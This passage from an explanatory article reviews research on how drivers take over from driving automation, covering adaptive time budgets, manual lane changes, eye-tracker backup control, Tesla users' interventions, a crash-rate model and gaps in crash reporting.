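- time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

A car could use sensors on the wheel and pedals, a camera and traffic information to predict how much time its driver needs to take over. A driver with both hands on a laptop would then get an earlier request than one who is already watching the road. Liang and colleagues expect takeovers to improve as drivers get more time to respond, level off, and then get slightly worse if the request comes so early that drivers treat it as a false alarm. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

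The time budgets recommended in ten earlier experiments give an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The individual buffers ranged from about 4 to 12 seconds. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was the longest or only one tested. The 6-second average therefore partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test, and a longer buffer might have worked better.

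Distance is also a problem for the proposal. A driver who needs 4 seconds would get 10 in total, so at 120 km/h the car would have to identify the problem 333 metres ahead. That is realistic for the end of a mapped motorway section, but much less so for a stopped car. The slowest takeovers may also be the hardest to predict. Two of the three slowest Volvo drivers with an early request had pressed the buttons incorrectly, which a camera could not have predicted. The proposal would not help drivers like the one in San Antonio either, because a silent failure leaves no time budget to adjust.

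### More manual driving

Regular manual tasks might keep drivers ready to take over without an alarm. Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes* with 85 BMW employees in a moving simulator. Each completed three rides of about 12 minutes with conditional automation and could answer quiz questions on a tablet. Every ride included four lane changes. On one ride, the car made them alone. On another, the driver switched the automation off and made them manually. On the third, the driver started each lane change with the indicator and kept hold of the wheel while the car steered.

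At the end of each ride, the car ahead braked hard for a crashed vehicle, and a takeover request gave drivers 4.7 seconds to avoid a collision. They either braked or changed lane. The table gives average times after the request for those who braked and the variation in steering angle for those who changed lane.

| | Automated lane changes | Shared lane changes | Manual lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
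| Start of braking | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Moment of hardest braking | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
| Variation in steering angle | 14.1° | 9.7° | 10.0° |
| Looking at the road during the ride | 10.5% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Satisfaction, from −2 to +2 | 1.26 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

After a ride with shared or manual lane changes, drivers reached full braking sooner and steered more steadily. Their smallest time to collision hardly differed, so they were not clearly safer. The benefit did not depend on much more attention to the road, which rose by only three or four percentage points.

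Drivers who shared the lane changes with the car were the slowest to start braking. Dillmann and colleagues suspect that these drivers were unsure how the car would react. If so, leaving part of the steering to the car could encourage drivers to wait, as they did in the Volvo experiments.

Everyone in this experiment had practised the emergency beforehand and then faced it three times, always with an alarm. The results therefore can't show whether manual lane changes help with a first failure or one that comes without a warning. Drivers also liked the manual lane changes less, and a carmaker may struggle to sell automation that regularly switches itself off.

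Bourrelly and colleagues recommended shorter automated periods, which would also have drivers take the wheel more often, but little evidence supports any particular time limit. The San Antonio crash happened even though the driver had recently switched between manual and automated driving several times.

### Automation as the backup

*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) reverses the roles of driver and automation. The person drives, and the automation steps in only when an eye tracker detects that the person has looked away for too long. The driver therefore doesn't have to supervise the automation for long periods.

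The researchers assigned 91 students to seven groups on a desktop simulator and analysed data from 89. Two groups supervised partial automation, four drove with different versions of the backup, and one drove without any automation. Each drive took under three minutes, and everyone played a memory game on a laptop at the same time. The automation could not detect the fallen tree that appeared after about one minute or the stalled motorcycle that appeared after two.

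Supervising drivers did not respond to 16 of 52 obstacles. In the group with their hands off the wheel, 10 of the 13 drivers did nothing about the first obstacle, a tree. Only two did nothing about the second, a motorcycle, although they had about 2 seconds to respond instead of 5. Poor first responses can evidently occur after a single minute of automation, but Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been unsure whether they could intervene.

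With the backup, drivers failed to notice or try to avoid only 3 of 102 obstacles. This comparison makes the design look better than it should. The researchers judged supervising drivers by their steering and braking, but judged those with the backup partly by an experimenter's notes. More importantly, 45 of the 102 encounters with the backup ended in a collision, compared with none of 24 in ordinary driving.

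In 19 of those collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. Another 18 resulted from faults in how the software combined the eye tracker with the automation, and in five nobody recorded whether the driver was aware of the obstacle. Better software might prevent many of these collisions. But the 19 failed attempts show that drivers still have to take over from backup automation, and they may have just looked up from something else when they do.

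The results on attention were more encouraging. Drivers with the backup were visually distracted 54% of the time, about the same as in ordinary driving (53%), while supervising drivers were distracted 75% of the time. One version of the backup reacted to eye movements only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something its sensors could detect. It controlled the car for 17% of the drive, compared with 56% for the version that reacted to eye movements alone, and did not measurably increase time off the road. The idea deserves a longer test with working software, but the experiment did not show that it prevents crashes.

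### When supervision can still make a car safer

Many owners of partially automated cars do intervene in time. Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving about why they switched the automation off. Often they expected it to fail, for example when turning at a junction, in heavy traffic or in bad weather. Some also described warnings or the automation shutting off after they had stopped monitoring the car.

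These drivers had learned the automation's weaknesses because they ran into them often. Nordhoff recruited them through Tesla forums and social media, so they were also enthusiasts, and 91% were men. As the software improves, owners will have fewer chances to learn its limits, and the failures that remain will be harder to anticipate.

Even so, worse supervision does not have to mean more crashes. Suppose the automation fails to handle a share *f* of hazards, and the supervising driver fails to handle a share *s* of those. The car then crashes in *f* × *s* of all hazards. If someone driving manually would crash in a share *m*, the supervised car is safer when

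- *f* × *s* < *m*

Suppose supervising drivers crash in 28% of the hazards that the automation misses, the same as the share of Volvo drivers who crashed, and manual drivers crash in 1% of all hazards. The automation then has to handle at least 96.4% of hazards by itself for the supervised car to be as safe as manual driving. If it missed 4%, the supervised car would crash in about 1.1% of hazards, slightly more than with manual driving. If the automation improved until it missed only 1%, crashes would fall by almost half, to 0.6% of hazards, even if drivers grew so complacent that they failed to handle 60% of the hazards it missed.

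This is the best argument for supervised automation, but it depends on numbers that nobody has measured. It also leaves out hazards that the automation creates, such as driving through a red light that a person would have stopped for. The Volvo crash rate comes from one difficult event, so it may be far too high or too low for other events.

Crash reports can't yet supply the missing numbers. Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, but the NTSB considers the national data incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. The module that should have recorded whether the car detected the Honda or sounded a collision warning stored nothing about the crash. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to record when the system was on, which alerts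 it gave and which faults occurred.
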